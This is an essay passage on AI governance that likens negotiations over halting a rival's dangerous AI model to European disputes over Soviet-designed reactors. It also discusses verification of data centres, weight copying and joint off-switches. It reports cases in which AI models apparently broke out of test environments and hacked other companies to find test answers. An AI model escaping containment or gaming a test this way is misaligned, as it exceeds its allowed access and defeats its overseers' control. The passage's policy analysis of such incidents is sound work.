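The nearest thing to an accident happened in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), two models belonging to the American company OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind and says no human directed it. Safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's own rules may have required it to pause development of the models.

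As evidence, the incident resembles the 1975 Greifswald fire more than the Chernobyl explosion. It exposed a weakness in containment, but people still have to estimate how much worse a failure of a more capable system would be. The case against the VVER-440/230 also rested on estimates, since no reactor of that type had suffered a disaster. Kozloduy is therefore a closer precedent than Ignalina, and the two sides at Kozloduy never agreed on how much danger remained.

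Large data centres stay in one place, as reactors do, but an inspector who walks through one cannot see what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access at first and develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was obeying the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They admit that this is speculative. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments start more modestly, by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are.

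Washington and Beijing have begun with less than that, agreeing in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A reporting channel could matter more for AI than for reactors. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident to other countries, but an escaped model produces no fallout, so a foreign government may learn of it only from the owner or a victim. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly what would happen after an alert.

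Sorting AI systems by danger is harder than sorting reactors, because the computing needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would fall below the threshold for needing approval. They therefore want to restrict research as well as computing. A VVER-440/230 reactor, by contrast, could still be recognised as one after 20 years, although Bulgaria's engineers disputed whether the label still fitted Units 3 and 4.

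Money could in principle play the same role as in Bulgaria and Lithuania. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two leading AI powers, finds that both would save on development costs and face a lower risk of catastrophe, and that these gains could pay for verification. But governments later broke the promises they made in return for the early reactor grants. The prospect of EU membership worked better, and for China the obvious equivalent is access to advanced chips. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), export controls on chips were not part of the discussion when Bessent proposed the system. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the ABC News report what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

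The United States has an understandable reason to withhold chips from a rival, since more chips would help the rival train and run the systems that the United States might want halted. Lithuania's entry into the EU, by contrast, did not make Ignalina more dangerous. As a partial answer, Scher and colleagues propose giving members access to AI computing for permitted uses while inspectors monitor the chips.

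### How an AI rival differs from a reactor owner

China is not applying to join anything that the United States controls, and American law does not reach its laboratories. A government can act quickly against a domestic company. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and the company disabled them for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) criticised the order for showing American developers that they could lose their main products with little warning. Nothing comparable binds a foreign state, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of rules on shutting AI down, lists the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 as non-binding.

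The record of such demands between great powers is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. According to a study by Boudreaux that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Boudreaux concludes that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

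A second difference is that the country making the demand probably runs similar systems itself. When the Lithuanian politician Julius Veselka told Western Europeans to close their own nuclear plants, he had a weak case, because they had no RBMKs. A Chinese official could say the same to Washington with much better reason. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models from both companies escaped internal testing and hacked into other companies. Hugging Face, the victim in July, could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the attack, according to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). Sherman (2026) notes that a Chinese open model helped with the defence.

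Germany gave good evidence of its sincerity by closing Greifswald, and it could do so without falling behind a rival, which an AI power that stopped alone might not be able to do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, some kinds of caution by the leading country raise the risk of catastrophe worldwide if its rival keeps racing, because the rival catches up when both systems are already very capable. This is a better reason for the leader to offer a joint halt than to demand that only its rival stop.

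A third difference is that a trained AI model can be copied. It consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a file of them can run the model on enough suitable chips. Inspectors can see that a reactor has no fuel, but they cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy of a file. Schneier on Security argues that attempts to pause or restrict AI are futile, partly because most apply in only one country and do not affect models that people run on their own machines. This argument is strong for models whose weights are already public, but too sweeping for the largest models, which need many expensive chips to do much work. Scher and colleagues accept part of it. They want development to halt before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control its use as well as further training.

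Being able to copy a model also makes a halt easier to accept. Bulgaria lost Kozloduy 3 and 4 permanently, whereas a developer can store a model for six months and restart it almost unchanged, although the developer loses customers and time in the meantime.

Finally, the worst harm feared from AI, human extinction, is a forecast. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of it at around 10%, while others put it much lower or higher. Even someone who accepts a high figure may doubt the proposed remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind the Institute's proposal. It points out that showing superintelligence to be dangerous does not show that a treaty is the best response or that states must sign it now. Bulgarians drew a similar distinction when they accepted that their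 reactors had faults but not that closure was the only remedy.

Governments in a dispute over AI would also have less time to argue. The EU could wait until 2006 for the closure of reactors that the EBRD had wanted closed in 1998. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a pause on AI holds only while each country still has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. It applies this condition to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under that plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

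### An example: A demands that B halt a model

In a hypothetical case, two rival countries, A and B, each have one leading AI company. B's newest model escapes from a test network and breaks into computers in several countries, including A. B reports the incident, and A demands that B switch the model off and delete its weights. A year earlier, a model of similar ability escaped from A's own company, which repaired the test network and went back to work within days.

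The four tests used for the reactor demands give A a poor result:

- **Gain:** A's company would win customers and increase its lead while B's model was off.
- **The same demand without the gain:** Nobody can know, but A could point to an ally or a company of its own that it had treated as strictly. It has no such case.
- **Similar systems:** A let its own model continue after a comparable failure.
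- **Cost:** A has offered to pay nothing and give up nothing.

B should therefore learn little from A's alarm. Suppose B's engineers see a 20% chance that their model cannot be safely contained. Under the invented rates used earlier for reactors, a demand from a state that gains from a halt would raise that chance to only about 27%, compared with about 69% for a demand from a state with nothing to gain. But the escape happened whatever A's motives are, and a 20% chance is already a good reason to stop the model and investigate.

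B could agree to stop and ask for four things in return.

The first thing B could ask for is that the same rule apply to A. If A's company also had to stop after an escape, A would gain much less from a false alarm, so its demand would be better evidence of danger. The reactor cases support this only indirectly. The closure agreements placed no matching duty on existing EU members, and complaints of unequal treatment lasted for decades. Lithuania and Bulgaria never got equal terms, but B is in a stronger position than they were.

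The second is an outside review by experts from countries without a competitor to either company. The reactor record suggests that such reviews help find and repair faults. The two governments would also need to agree beforehand on what each finding would lead to. The peer review at Kozloduy left Bulgarians angrier because its good result changed nothing.

Payment has the most precedent. A could cover the cost of the review and some of B's lost income, ideally in instalments, since the donors of 1993 paid early and then had nothing left to withhold. Money would not prove A's good faith, and B might not need it if B is rich. Access to computing for permitted work might be worth more to B.

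Fourth, A's demand should say what would allow B to restart the model. The EU refused to set such a condition for Kozloduy 3 and 4 after Bulgaria had broken its first promise, but B has broken no such promise to A. Without a way to restart, B would have little reason to make the model safer. Lithuania's boycott of Astravets likewise gave Belarus little reason to make the plant safer.

The best precedent for negotiating a halt to a rival's dangerous AI system is the 1996 compromise over Unit 1 of Bulgaria's Kozloduy nuclear plant. Bulgaria stopped the reactor for tests that the European Commission had agreed to pay for. It accepted a temporary halt because it knew what the engineers would test and could hope to run the reactor again.

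A and B would find it harder to agree on the test. Engineers can measure the temperature below which steel becomes brittle, but they have no comparable measurement for an AI system. Scher and colleagues say nobody can be certain how a model will act in situations unlike its training. They would lift their own, much broader halt only after alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, had been successful for years. B is unlikely to accept such an open-ended condition for one model. The two governments could settle for a narrower test, in which outside experts use the same model to try to break out of the repaired test network. If the experts failed, that would show that B had fixed the known fault, but not that the model was otherwise safe.

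A should not insist that B delete the system's weights either, because A could not confirm that B had destroyed every copy, and B would lose the chance to restart. B could instead lock the weights away under joint supervision while inspectors watched the large groups of chips that a hidden copy would need to run at scale. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a related idea, an off-switch that rival states would control jointly. Either arrangement would require B to let A's inspectors into its most valuable data centres, and B would have good reason to ask for the same access in return.
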